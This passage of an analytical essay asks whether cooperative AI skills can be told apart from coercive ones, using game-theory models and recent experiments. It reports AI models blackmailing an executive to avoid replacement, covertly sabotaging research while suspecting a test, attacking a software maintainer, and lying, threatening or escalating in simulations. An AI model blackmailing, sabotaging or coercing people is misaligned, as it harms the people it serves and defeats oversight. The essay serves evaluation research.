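Ana also has a reason to keep Ben from gaining the skills, because she gets 4 a year while he lacks them and only 3 once he has them. Dafoe and colleagues argue that it is in people's interests to help others become better cooperators. In this example, that is true for Ana only if she can teach Ben to cooperate while keeping the coercive skill to herself. She would then get 3 + 4 = 7 a year, and he would get 3 − 5 = −2.

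Equal skill also gives less protection if attacking is easier than defending. Suppose neither Ana nor Ben can block the other. Each attack takes 4 from the victim and destroys another 1, so each of them gains 4, loses 5, and ends up with 2 after counting the gains from cooperation. If each attack destroyed 4 instead of 1, each would lose 8 and end up with −1. The transfers cancel out in both cases, so the attacks reduce each person's total by the amount destroyed.

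*The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a mathematical model of AI in cybersecurity, measures this balance with an "arms race ratio". The ratio divides the effect of a little more offensive AI by the effect of a little more defensive AI, so defenders have the advantage when it is below 1. In the model, offensive AI strengthens attacks and makes existing AI defences less effective. The second effect is zero until someone builds AI defences, so a ratio measured before then could look too favourable to defenders.

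*Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (2025) reports early tests in which attacking and defending agents could each adapt by retraining after the other improved. It warns that organisations without the resources to update their defences would be exposed, and that defenders might not keep up if AI agents could devise new attacks within minutes. Hammond and colleagues expect conflict to become cheaper and more widespread if AI improves attack more than defence.

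Inequality can also destroy far more than the 1 lost in the two-party model. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four language-model agents draw money from a shared pool for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left doubled after each round, up to a limit of $120, so taking too much in one round cut everyone's later income. With equal powers, GPT-5 agents kept the pool going to the end in all five runs and together earned an average of 925. Borah then made one agent a "king" who moved last and could take everything left. The pool lasted only 3.8 rounds on average, and the group's earnings fell to 185.

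The same model played every role, so the difference came from the rules, not unequal skill. Few negotiators have a king's power to empty the pool. The outcome also depended on how the model used that power, since groups of GPT-4o agents kept the pool from running out in every run, even with a king.

### Does nuclear deterrence support the argument?

Dafoe and colleagues argue that deterrence can make even destructive skills cancel out. They say nuclear weapons have not made the world more destructive, because leaders armed with them have become much less aggressive towards each other.

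There is only one history to observe, so eight decades without a nuclear war cannot rule out a risk that most people would consider unacceptable. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would still be about 45 per cent (0.99 to the power of 80). Trade, alliances and memories of the Second World War may also explain some of the restraint.

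The example also covers only countries that have the weapons. The only nuclear attacks in war took place in 1945, when the United States had the bomb and Japan did not, which fits the unequal case in the two-party model. Since then, governments have tried to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. At most, the example suggests that a few well-matched governments can deter each other, which offers little support for spreading a dangerous skill widely.

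Deterrence also requires knowing whom to punish. A country can usually tell who launched a missile, but the victim of automated fraud or a computer break-in may never find out who did it.

AI agents might not share the caution of human leaders either. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and co-authors in which language models controlled eight simulated countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts in some way, even though they had peaceful alternatives. Newer models may behave differently, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that evenly matched AI agents will restrain themselves.

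### Survivors and victims

The historical argument relies on two long trends. In evolution, single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms, and some animals came to live in colonies and societies. People later moved from tribes to cities, states and worldwide trade.

This argument is open to survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a strategy only by the cases that lasted. Suppose 100 groups try to build large states and 10 succeed, while 20 of 100 groups of raiders survive. A historian who studied only the ten states would find ten examples of successful cooperation and miss that raiding worked twice as often. A fair test would also count the failed attempts to build states.

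Smaller and parasitic forms have not disappeared, either. Bacteria are still everywhere, parasites live on large organisms, and criminal gangs operate inside powerful states.

Even where large structures won, their success harmed many people. Empires often grew by conquest, so their size is evidence of coercion as well as cooperation. The Atlantic slave trade relied on close cooperation between investors, insurers, shipowners and governments, and it inflicted enormous suffering on enslaved people. Dafoe and colleagues themselves think that competition between groups probably drove the great transitions, which implies that many groups lost. This history shows that cooperation can grow to a very large scale, but it is much weaker evidence that the growth was good for everyone affected.

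### When unequal AI agents negotiate

Experiments since 2025 have measured what happens when AI agents of unequal strength bargain for their users. They mostly test hard bargaining, since an agent can refuse a bad offer. A weaker agent therefore usually gets a smaller share of a gain, whereas the victim of coercion in the two-party model loses 5.

For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees $100 each in December 2025 and had Claude agents trade their real belongings for them. It ran four versions of the market. In two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The goods changed hands in only one version, in which everyone had Opus.

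For the same item, Opus agents got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers than Haiku agents did. The average price was about $20, so each difference was 12 or 13 per cent of that. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The estimates compare completed deals, so they may overstate the advantage if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

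People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a fairness scale where 4 was the midpoint, deals made by Haiku agents scored 4.06 and those made by Opus agents scored 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. This weakens the idea that users will catch up over time, because people who don't know they are losing have little reason to get a better agent.

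Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a similar pattern in older models haggling over cars, electronics and property. Weaker models received 7 to 14 per cent less as sellers, and paid 1 to 2 per cent more as buyers, than DeepSeek-R1 did when it represented both sides. The effect on profit can be much larger than the effect on price. A shop that pays 80 for an item and sells it for 93 instead of 100 loses 7 per cent of the price but 35 per cent of its profit.

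Such losses would cancel out only if they are transfers from one side to the other. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini to negotiate supply contracts. GPT-5.2 took about 65 per cent of the gains as the seller and 52 per cent as the buyer. Leaving aside the cost of delay, the mixed pairs created about as much value as evenly matched ones, so the stronger model gained almost all of what the weaker one lost. Dafoe and colleagues expect equal skill to remove this kind of harm.

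Equally skilled agents are harder to identify when they come from different companies. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the strongest models Liang and Xu tested, kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to the leading models from OpenAI and Google. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, found a substantial gap in bargaining between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, although they scored very similarly on general benchmarks. Giving everyone a model with a similar score might therefore still leave some people with much worse negotiators.

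Some weak agents lose money rather than just getting a small share of the gains. When Liang and Xu had each of nine models bargain with a copy of itself, models in the weakest tier agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. The rate was 0.6 per cent in the middle tier and zero in the top tier. A simple program that rejected loss-making contracts could protect users from these losses without making their agents better at bargaining.

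Evenly matched agents also wasted some of their possible gains. The copies took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, while the theoretical benchmark was 1.25. Under the researchers' assumptions about how fast gains shrink with delay, the delay used up 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gains. In the two-party model, this would be like Ana and Ben each spending between 0.6 and 1 of their 3 on the contest.

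The size of the gap also depends on the game. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports that in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, a Llama agent among Claude agents earned 0.02 on average, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. A Claude agent among GPT agents earned 2.00, the same as the GPT agents. The gaps were smaller in games where one agent's compliance did not directly benefit the agents that didn't comply.

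However, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* examines 2,583 emails between agents running competing vending-machine businesses and finds no evidence that stronger models particularly exploited weaker ones. This result concerns only what the agents wrote, so stronger models could still have made more money by running their businesses better.

But the emails also give reason to doubt that bad behaviour on both sides cancels out. The odds that an agent would send a false, manipulative, collusive or threatening email were 1.65 times as high if it had recently received one from the same competitor. This is only a correlation, although it held when the researchers compared each agent with itself at different times. Misconduct may reinforce itself, as Dafoe and colleagues expect cooperation to do.

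### What equal access would require

Access to AI agents can be unequal even if everyone has one. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether people can get an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Two people with the same model still have unequal access if one can afford to run a hundred copies, or if only one person's agent can connect to the databases and payment systems it needs. Companies may offer cheap basic agents to attract users and charge more for agents that plan better or work more reliably.

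Sharp and colleagues also point out that agents could reduce existing inequality. A shopper today often faces a company with far more information and bargaining experience. A widely available agent that compared prices and flagged deceptive offers would narrow that gap, even if the company had a better agent.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies, a baseline service for everyone and credentials that ensure agents deal only with others of similar ability, but doubts that a solution will come easily. Matching by ability would prevent the encounters in which Ben loses 5, but a shop that earns more from customers with weak agents has little reason to turn them away. A customer with a weak agent who needs a particular insurer or landlord can't always wait for one whose agent is equally weak, so a baseline service would have to be good enough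 to deal with strong agents.

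## Can tests tell cooperative skill from coercive skill?

Matching agents by ability and finding out which skills are cooperation-biased would both require a way to measure ability. Researchers have tested AI models on both cooperation and coercion, but the scores often mix what a model can do with what it tends to do.

### Ability and willingness

Suppose a test gives two models 1,000 chances each to get their way by making a threat. Model A makes 50 threats and Model B makes 800, and each model succeeds 40 times. Both models get their way in 4 per cent of their chances, but 80 per cent of A's threats work, compared with 5 per cent of B's. If someone retrained both models to make a threat at every chance, and the same share of their threats worked, A would make 16 times as many successful threats as B.

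The two models differ in both capabilities and propensities, but the differences cancel out in the score. A high score in a cooperation game can be just as ambiguous. An agent that cooperates in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma may be good at recognising partners it can trust, or it may cooperate with everyone, including partners who exploit it. It may also be able to exploit others but have learned not to.

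The Cooperative AI Foundation asks grant applicants to distinguish capabilities from propensities. It says it is particularly likely to fund metrics that separate desirable uses of a capability from undesirable ones. Such metrics are hard to design because an agent can exploit its partner while most of their moves are cooperative.

### Extortion that looks like cooperation

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can force an unequal split on the other. Suppose Ana and Ben play many rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Mutual defection would give them 1 each. Ana can choose a strategy that makes her average gain above 1 three times as large as Ben's, whatever he does:

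Ana's average − 1 = 3 × (Ben's average − 1)

Her strategy depends only on what happened in the previous round.

| Previous round | Chance that Ana cooperates next | Change from her last move | Ana's gain above 1, minus three times Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only Ana cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only Ben cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

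In the third column, cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0. For example, after both cooperate, Ana's chance of cooperating falls by 4/26, from 1 to 11/13. The last column shows how far the round departed from the three-to-one split. When both cooperate, each gains 2 above the mutual-defection payoff, so the entry is 2 − 3 × 2 = −4.

Over a long game, the changes in the third column must average zero, because Ana's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. Every number in the last column is 26 times the number beside it, so the last column must also average zero, which is the three-to-one relation. Ben's choices affect how often each kind of round occurs, but they cannot change the relation.

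Ben does best by always cooperating. If Ana then defects in a fraction *f* of rounds, she averages 3 + 2*f* and he averages 3 − 3*f*. Putting these averages into the relation gives 2 + 2*f* = 3(2 − 3*f*), so *f* is 4/11. Ben averages about 1.91 and Ana about 3.73. If he always defected, they would both average about 1.

A simple test could mistake this extortion for successful cooperation, because the only sign of it is how Ana and Ben divide their gains. Ben cooperates in every round and Ana in 64 per cent of them. Their combined payoff averages 5.64 a round, compared with 6 for full cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, so they achieve 91 per cent of the possible improvement.

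The same formula can also produce fair play. Press and Dyson show that changing the multiple from 3 to 1 can produce tit-for-tat, in which Ana copies Ben's last move. An agent that can calculate one strategy can calculate the other, so the difference is which multiple it chooses.

People's responses may not show whether a strategy is cooperative or coercive either. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments that paired people with computer players using extortionate or generous strategies. Once people had learned the game, they cooperated at similar rates with both. Extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer.

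To detect extortion, an observer could look for a fixed relation between the two players' gains. But *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that extortion by definition requires a precise algebraic relationship between the probabilities of cooperating. An agent that came close would not strictly count as an extorter, though its partner would hardly notice the difference.

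Theory of mind can help the victim. Ben will end up giving in to Ana if he only adjusts his own moves to raise his score, but if he realises that she might change her strategy, he can refuse to cooperate until she offers better terms. Refusing lowers both their scores, and Press and Dyson note that it is futile if Ana has fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention. A test that counted only cooperative moves would mark Ben down for resisting.

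### Shaping what others learn

In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on what another agent will learn. Ordinary learning agents treat each other as fixed parts of their surroundings, and in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they reliably end up defecting.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes two earlier methods. One of them, LOLA, published in 2018, made each agent account for how its behaviour would change the other's next round of learning. Two LOLA agents playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma developed tit-for-tat. However, LOLA required information about how the opponent learned, and it considered only the immediate effect on the opponent.

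M-FOS, published in 2022, dealt with both problems by adding an outer program that tracked how the opponent changed over many games and adjusted the agent's strategy in response. It outperformed LOLA-based agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Accounting for an opponent's learning over many games can therefore help an agent gain an advantage over the opponent as well as escape mutual defection.

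Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to language models, using Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. An ordinary learner updated after every 20-round game. The "shaper" updated only after five games, so it could learn how its behaviour had changed the opponent. The table shows the average payoff per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
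|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the stag hunt, the shaper led its opponent to join it in hunting the stag, which is the best outcome for both players. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, it earned close to the maximum of 4 per round in this version, at its opponent's expense. It cooperated at first, then held its cooperation at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it.

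The shaper's opponent did much worse than Ben does against Ana. Ben averages 1.91, which is more than he would get from mutual defection. The shaper led its opponent to learn a strategy that earned only 0.10, when always defecting would have earned at least 1.

In the last version, the researchers doubled the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left every other payoff unchanged. The shaper then used its influence to get both players to cooperate. The training method was the same in both versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and only the shaper's goal changed.

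Giving both players' payoffs equal weight in the shaper's objective did not work as well, because it favoured an outcome in which the shaper cooperated and the opponent defected. An agent that aims to maximise total welfare can therefore still teach its partner to exploit it.

The experiments used one small model, which could choose only between two moves in each game and could not talk. The opponents also kept learning from their games with the shaper, so the results may not apply to a model that does not learn from its interactions. Still, a developer who tested the method only on the stag hunt would have concluded that it teaches cooperation very well.

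### Coercion between AI agents

Language-model agents can also influence each other by arguing, lying or making threats. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion, deception and coercion separately. They instructed one agent, the influencer, to use one of the three on another agent, and compared the results with runs without such an instruction.

In three of the five settings, the influencer's goal was to get a reviewer to approve something that the rules gave grounds to reject, such as computer code with a security flaw. In the other two, the agents were peers arranging a meeting for their users or working together on AI research. The review and scheduling tasks used six models as influencers and three as targets, and produced more than 52,000 usable transcripts.

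The table shows how many percentage points each instruction added to the approval rate in the review tasks. The last column includes only runs in which the influencer attempted what it was told to do without breaking its other instructions.

| Instruction | All runs | Runs that followed the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | +18.9 | +17.7 |
| Deceive | +31.2 | +35.5 |
| Coerce | +5.7 | +15.0 |

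The gap in the bottom row comes largely from refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95 per cent of its runs, which lowered the average but is not evidence that it would be bad at coercion. Looking only at the runs that followed the instructions removes most of this problem, but those runs may differ from the rest in other ways. An alternative estimate that uses every run puts the effect of attempting coercion at 9.5 points, or about 6 after allowing for a likely bias.

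Even the smaller figure may not measure the effect of the threats. Smith and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made threats in the review tasks but won approval in 18 per cent of its coercion runs. Kimi K2.6 threatened the reviewer in 98 per cent of its runs and won approval no more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 made threats in all of their runs and won approval in only 13 and 12 per cent of them. The influencers nearly always argued their case as well, and no reviewer gave a threat as its reason for approving. The arguments alone may have persuaded the reviewers, or the reviewers may have given in to the threats and used the arguments to justify their approval.

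The other measurements have similar problems. In the review tasks, influencers made false claims in 57 per cent of persuasion runs, despite instructions not to. They could also keep trying after a rejection, while in the comparison runs the reviewer's first decision was final, so part of every increase may come from the extra attempts.

The scheduling task comes closer to comparing fair bargaining with coercion, because the comparison runs told the influencer to negotiate fairly for its user.

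| Instruction | Influencer got its preferred time | No meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | not given |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

The influencer got the preferred time far more often through coercion than through fair negotiation, but nearly half of the coercion attempts ended with no meeting, which was bad for both users. That share may be too high, because the coercion runs allowed fewer messages than the others. The scores also measure only how well the influencer did for its own user, not how good it was at finding a time that suited both people.

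A model's refusal to coerce is weak evidence about how it uses other forms of influence. In the research task, influencers secretly aimed to steer their partners towards unproductive work, and persuasion added an average of 21 points to the rate at which partners changed direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused almost every instruction to coerce, but when it tried to persuade another copy of itself, the increase was over 62 points.

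*Inter-Agent Influence* mainly tests how well agents can influence others when told to. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) focuses on what agents choose to do. Adl and Williams had eight leading models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 simulated games about American pressure to acquire Greenland. They used the models' choices to estimate how much weight each model placed on self-interest, reciprocity, equality, norms and keeping commitments.

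All eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised possible American coercion. In the English-language games, stressing international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back close to its usual level. A test that used only one description of the crisis could therefore make a model look aggressive or restrained, depending on the description.

The results also show that a peaceful outcome is not always a cooperative one. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9 per cent of the games that met the researchers' quality checks. DeepSeek V3.2, the most successful of the three models that managed it, worked entirely through Denmark. A score for avoiding conflict would reward that strategy even though it bypassed the Greenlanders.

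### Blackmail tests and retests

The best-known tests of coercion by AI models also measure propensity. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported simulations in which models managed a fictional company's email. In the main blackmail test, the model had no instructions to blackmail anyone, but it found compromising information about an executive and learned that he planned to replace it with a system that had opposing goals.

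Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent, GPT-4o in 15 per cent and Qwen3-235B in 9 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick never attempted it with the same instructions. When models faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals, they showed no such behaviour.

These rates do not predict how often the models would blackmail people in ordinary use. Anthropic had deliberately closed off the ethical ways for a model to protect its goals, and said it knew of no real case of this kind. A member of its alignment team later told a journalist that the exercise was meant to give policymakers a vivid example of the risk (quoted in Willison, 2026).

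The tests also counted attempts without measuring how well they would have worked. A clumsy threat and an effective one both counted as blackmail, so a model that attempted blackmail 96 per cent of the time could have been less skilled at it than one that did so 9 per cent of the time.

According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says that its models have not attempted blackmail in this test since Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* attributes the earlier models' behaviour largely to safety training that consisted mostly of chat and did not cover agents using tools. The improvement shows that training can change a model's propensity to coerce, but not that the newer models would be less skilled at blackmail if someone got them to attempt it.

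*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a small independent retest of 48 runs on four models, split evenly between the blackmail scenario and one about leaking company secrets. The models clearly refused to leak the secrets. Some of the blackmail answers were cut off, but in each of those the model had rejected blackmail before the cutoff. The researchers concluded that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios. Models may have learned about the published ones during training, so their refusals are weak evidence of how they would behave in a new situation.

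Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested new situations and found other kinds of misconduct. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a research project in 11 of 20 runs. It also remarked in 12 of the 20 that it might be in a test, so these results may not reflect how it acts elsewhere. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by such results, since a low rate may only mean that the researchers did not find the version of the scenario most likely to produce misconduct.

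They also mention a real incident in which a maintainer of Matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. One case can't establish how common such behaviour is, but it shows that an agent can attempt coercion outside a laboratory.

### Attempts to measure the skills apart

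Welfare Diplomacy, a game that researchers introduced in 2023, was an early attempt at a better test of cooperation. In the board game Diplomacy, players compete to conquer territory. In the new version, they also earn points by spending on their population's welfare instead of on armies, so everyone can do well if they keep the peace. In the researchers' tests, agents built on leading language models of the time achieved high total welfare but were easy to exploit.

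Those agents would have scored very well on a test that measured only total welfare. A New York University project, which the Cooperative AI Foundation funded from 2024 to 2025, therefore set out to use the game to test both whether agents could form stable, high-welfare coalitions with strangers and whether they could withstand exploitative strategies. Testing both separates agents that cooperate well from agents that are easy to exploit. But resisting exploitation is a defensive skill, and an agent could have it without being any good at coercing others.

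The foundation has also granted 639,830 Swedish kronor for 2025 and 2026 to *AI Coercive Capabilities: Concepts and Measurements*, a project led by Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University. The project aims to develop practical ways to measure coercive capabilities and to model the risks at different levels of ability.

Hatz also co-authored *Inter-Agent Influence*, which defines and measures coercion much as her project proposed. The paper's acknowledgements do not mention the grant, so it may not have come from the project. It does not measure how much a gain in coercive skill adds to cooperation, or how much a gain in cooperative skill adds to coercion.

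A University of Michigan project focuses on cooperative skill. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds it, the project aims to measure both how much agents care about others' welfare and how competently they promote it. An agent that means well but negotiates badly would then score differently from a skilled negotiator that is indifferent to others.

### What a convincing test would need

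To find out whether a skill is cooperation-biased, researchers would need to test the same model on matched cooperative and coercive tasks, before and after training it in that skill. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a separate shaper for each game, so they did not show what happens when an agent trained to cooperate has a chance to exploit someone. Smith and colleagues tested the same models in several settings, but did not train them in a skill or score how well they cooperated.

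Suppose a laboratory has two ways of training a negotiating agent. In the cooperative task, the agent and a partner can create up to £100 by finding a good deal. In the coercive task, the partner already has £100 and the agent can use threats to take some of it. The partners and the amount of information are the same in both tasks.

| | Value created in the cooperative task | Money taken in the coercive task |
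|---|---|---|
| Before training | £40 | £20 |
| After method A | £60 | £40 |
| After method B | £55 | £22 |

Method A adds £20 to both scores. Method B adds £15 to the cooperative score and only £2 to the coercive one, so it is the better candidate even though it produces a slightly weaker negotiator. The laboratory would also need to give another copy of the model the same amount of unrelated training, in case any training improves both scores.

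The coercive score would be misleading if the agent refused to make threats. Researchers could test a version trained not to refuse, with instructions to get as much money as possible. This would give a better estimate of what a malicious user could achieve. They could then test the ordinary version without those instructions to see what it tends to do.

Both tasks would need new scenarios and several kinds of partner. Smith and colleagues found that an agent's influence varied substantially with the model it faced, so results against one partner may not apply to others. Some partners should also learn between games, or the test could miss the kind of exploitation the shapers achieved. Researchers should record how the parties divide any gains, because otherwise Ana's extortion of Ben would look like a 91 per cent success.

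Detecting small differences would take a lot of testing. Smith and colleagues ran each combination of models and scenario 100 times, enough to reliably detect only effects of roughly 13 to 25 points or more. If training raised the success rate of an agent's threats from 20 to 22 per cent, researchers would need about 6,500 runs before training and another 6,500 afterwards to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With only 100 runs at each stage, they would probably find no significant increase and could wrongly conclude that training had not made the agent better at coercion.

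## Can resistance to misuse be proved?

Even a large test covers only the tasks, partners and instructions that researchers thought to include. A mathematical proof can cover cases nobody has tried, as long as its assumptions hold. Whether anyone could prove that a cooperative skill resists misuse depends on how strong the claim is.

### Three strengths of claim

The weakest claim is that a skill does more good than harm on average over a stated list of situations. A stronger claim is that it does more good than harm in each situation on the list. The strongest is that it never lowers welfare in any situation, whatever its users want.

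Suppose researchers measure the effects of a new negotiating skill in three settings.

| Setting | Good done | Harm done | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| House sales | 6 | 1 | +5 |
| Pay talks | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Ransom negotiations | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The average net effect is +2, so the weakest claim holds. The second claim fails because of the ransom negotiations, but it would have held if the researchers had left them off the list. Both claims therefore mean little unless the researchers explain how they chose the settings.

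Good tests can support the first two claims, but no number of tests can establish the third, and a single counterexample defeats it. One counterexample is an extorter who uses the skill to find the mildest threat that works. A developer might reply that the extorter is at fault and that vetting users would solve the problem, but that reply is harder to give when everyone involved is honest.

### An accurate forecast that hurts everyone

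The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that public information can leave everyone worse off if it arrives before people have insured one another. Suppose disease will destroy the whole crop of one of two farmers, with each equally likely to lose it. The other will harvest 10. Both dislike risk, so suppose a harvest of *x* is worth √*x* to them.

If they agree beforehand to share, each is sure to get 5, which is worth √5, or about 2.24. If an accurate forecast reveals which farmer will be unlucky before they agree, the lucky one no longer has a reason to share. Before the forecast, each farmer then has an even chance of 10 or nothing, which is worth ½ × √10, or about 1.58.

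Nobody lied or made a threat, and the forecaster may have meant well. The total harvest is still 10, so a researcher who measured only the total would not notice any loss.

Forecasts usually help because people can act on them. Suppose the forecast lets the unlucky farmer save part of the crop. Without a sharing agreement, both farmers are better off with the forecast only if it saves more than about 1.7 units of the crop. If they sign the agreement first, any saving helps both of them. Saving 2 units, for example, gives each farmer 6. A rule that delayed forecasts until farmers had signed their contracts would remove the harm without making the forecaster less skilled.

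### When extra information is safe

In 2003 the game theorists Bassan, Gossner, Scarsini and Zamir identified a condition under which extra information cannot hurt the players in this way. The condition is that, once the players have the information, one outcome gives every player their highest available payoff. The players can then reach that outcome, and it is stable because none of them would gain by changing their choice alone. No stable outcome with less information gives any player more.

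They also showed that the condition is hard to relax. If no combination in a set of possible payoffs is best for everyone, then in some game with those payoffs a player can do better with less information.

The two stag hunters meet the condition, since both do best by hunting the stag together. Better information still does not guarantee that they will, because each may fear being left to hunt it alone. The farmers do not meet the condition, because each would most like to keep a full harvest. Ana and Ben in the Prisoner's Dilemma do not meet it either, because Ana's best result, 5, leaves Ben with nothing.

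The theorem is therefore least informative about settings where the parties want different outcomes, which is also where they have the most reason to exploit each other. Its guarantee protects only the players. Two burglars planning a break-in, for example, may agree completely on the best outcome, and accurate information about the alarm will help them both.

### Improving a conflict without predicting it

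Safe Pareto improvements are the strongest formal candidate for a guarantee in mixed-motive settings. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces them with an example in which two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each country's parliament lets a representative decide whether to send troops to seize the desert or use them only to defend the country's existing borders.

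| | Country B seizes | Country B defends |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A seizes** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Country A defends** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments don't know what their representatives will do and may disagree about what is likely, but they can still agree to change the instructions. Each tells its representative to leave the army at home and either send the country's leader to claim the desert or make no claim. Each also tells its representative to value a clash between the two claims at −3 for each country, the same as war, although the real result is 1 each.

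The representatives now face the same choice as before under different names. If they would have gone to war, they will both claim the desert, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Every other result stays the same. So the new instructions can't leave either country worse off, and neither has to predict how often war would have broken out. If each representative would have tried to seize the desert a quarter of the time, war would have broken out in one case in 16, and the new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

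Each parliament has to make its instructions conditional on the other's. A country that left its army at home while the other sent troops would get −5.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's guarantee requires two assumptions about the representatives. They must never choose an option when another is better whatever the other side does, and they must play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), which studies promises that others can check afterwards, also assumes that players treat equivalent games alike. The second assumption is reasonable for software that is given only the payoffs, but a human general might find it hard to treat an argument between two leaders over a desert as seriously as a war.

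### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. An agent adopts a new goal that does not matter to the agent's owner, so that threateners can target that goal instead of something the owner values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post in 2017.

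In the threat game, the target holds 10 and the threatener demands 4. Suppose the target's owner creates a worthless digital token and designs the agent to treat the token's deletion as a loss of 6. The threatener can now threaten to delete the token instead of attacking the target's real assets. Suppose either action would lower the threatener's payoff by 1.

| | Threatener | Target, if the threat is to real assets | Target, if the threat is to the token |
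|---|---|---|---|
| The target pays | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| The target refuses and the threatener acts | −1 | 4 | 10 |

The token works only if the agent gives in to threats against the token as often as it would give in to threats against the real assets. If the agent ignored threats to the token, the threatener would go back to targeting the real assets.

Suppose the agent pays half the time. The target keeps an average of 5 when the threats are real and 8 when they are aimed at the token. The threatener averages 1.5 either way, so the owner may need to give it a small incentive to switch to threatening the token. For example, if deleting the token lowers the threatener's payoff by only 0.9, the threatener's average rises to 1.55.

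Both sides are then better off than with real threats, but the target still loses 4 whenever it pays. If it always pays, the token makes no difference. Surrogate goals therefore limit the destruction that threats cause but don't prevent extortion.

They could even encourage more threats. If deleting a token cost nothing, a threatener would profit if any targets paid, rather than only if more than 20 per cent did. The law could make this worse, because a court that would fine someone for a real attack might not fine them for deleting a worthless token.

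The version in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* guards against this by having the agent treat the two kinds of threat alike only when they cost the threatener almost the same. The deterrent would remain only if that cost included any expected fine.

### When would both sides agree?

An improvement that is good for everyone can still fail because someone refuses to adopt it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study when players would choose to adopt such an improvement. In their main example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting. Suppose it is between Ana and Ben. Meeting on Monday is worth 3 to Ana and 1 to Ben, Tuesday is worth 1 to Ana and 3 to Ben, and Wednesday is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different days, there is no meeting and Ana and Ben both get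 0.

Each assistant may insist on its owner's favourite day because it expects the other to give in. To avoid ending up with no meeting, the owners can use programs that renegotiate. Each program reads the other's code and works out what would happen if both followed their original plans. If the plans clash and both programs propose the same improvement, such as Wednesday, they adopt it. Otherwise they keep to their original plans.

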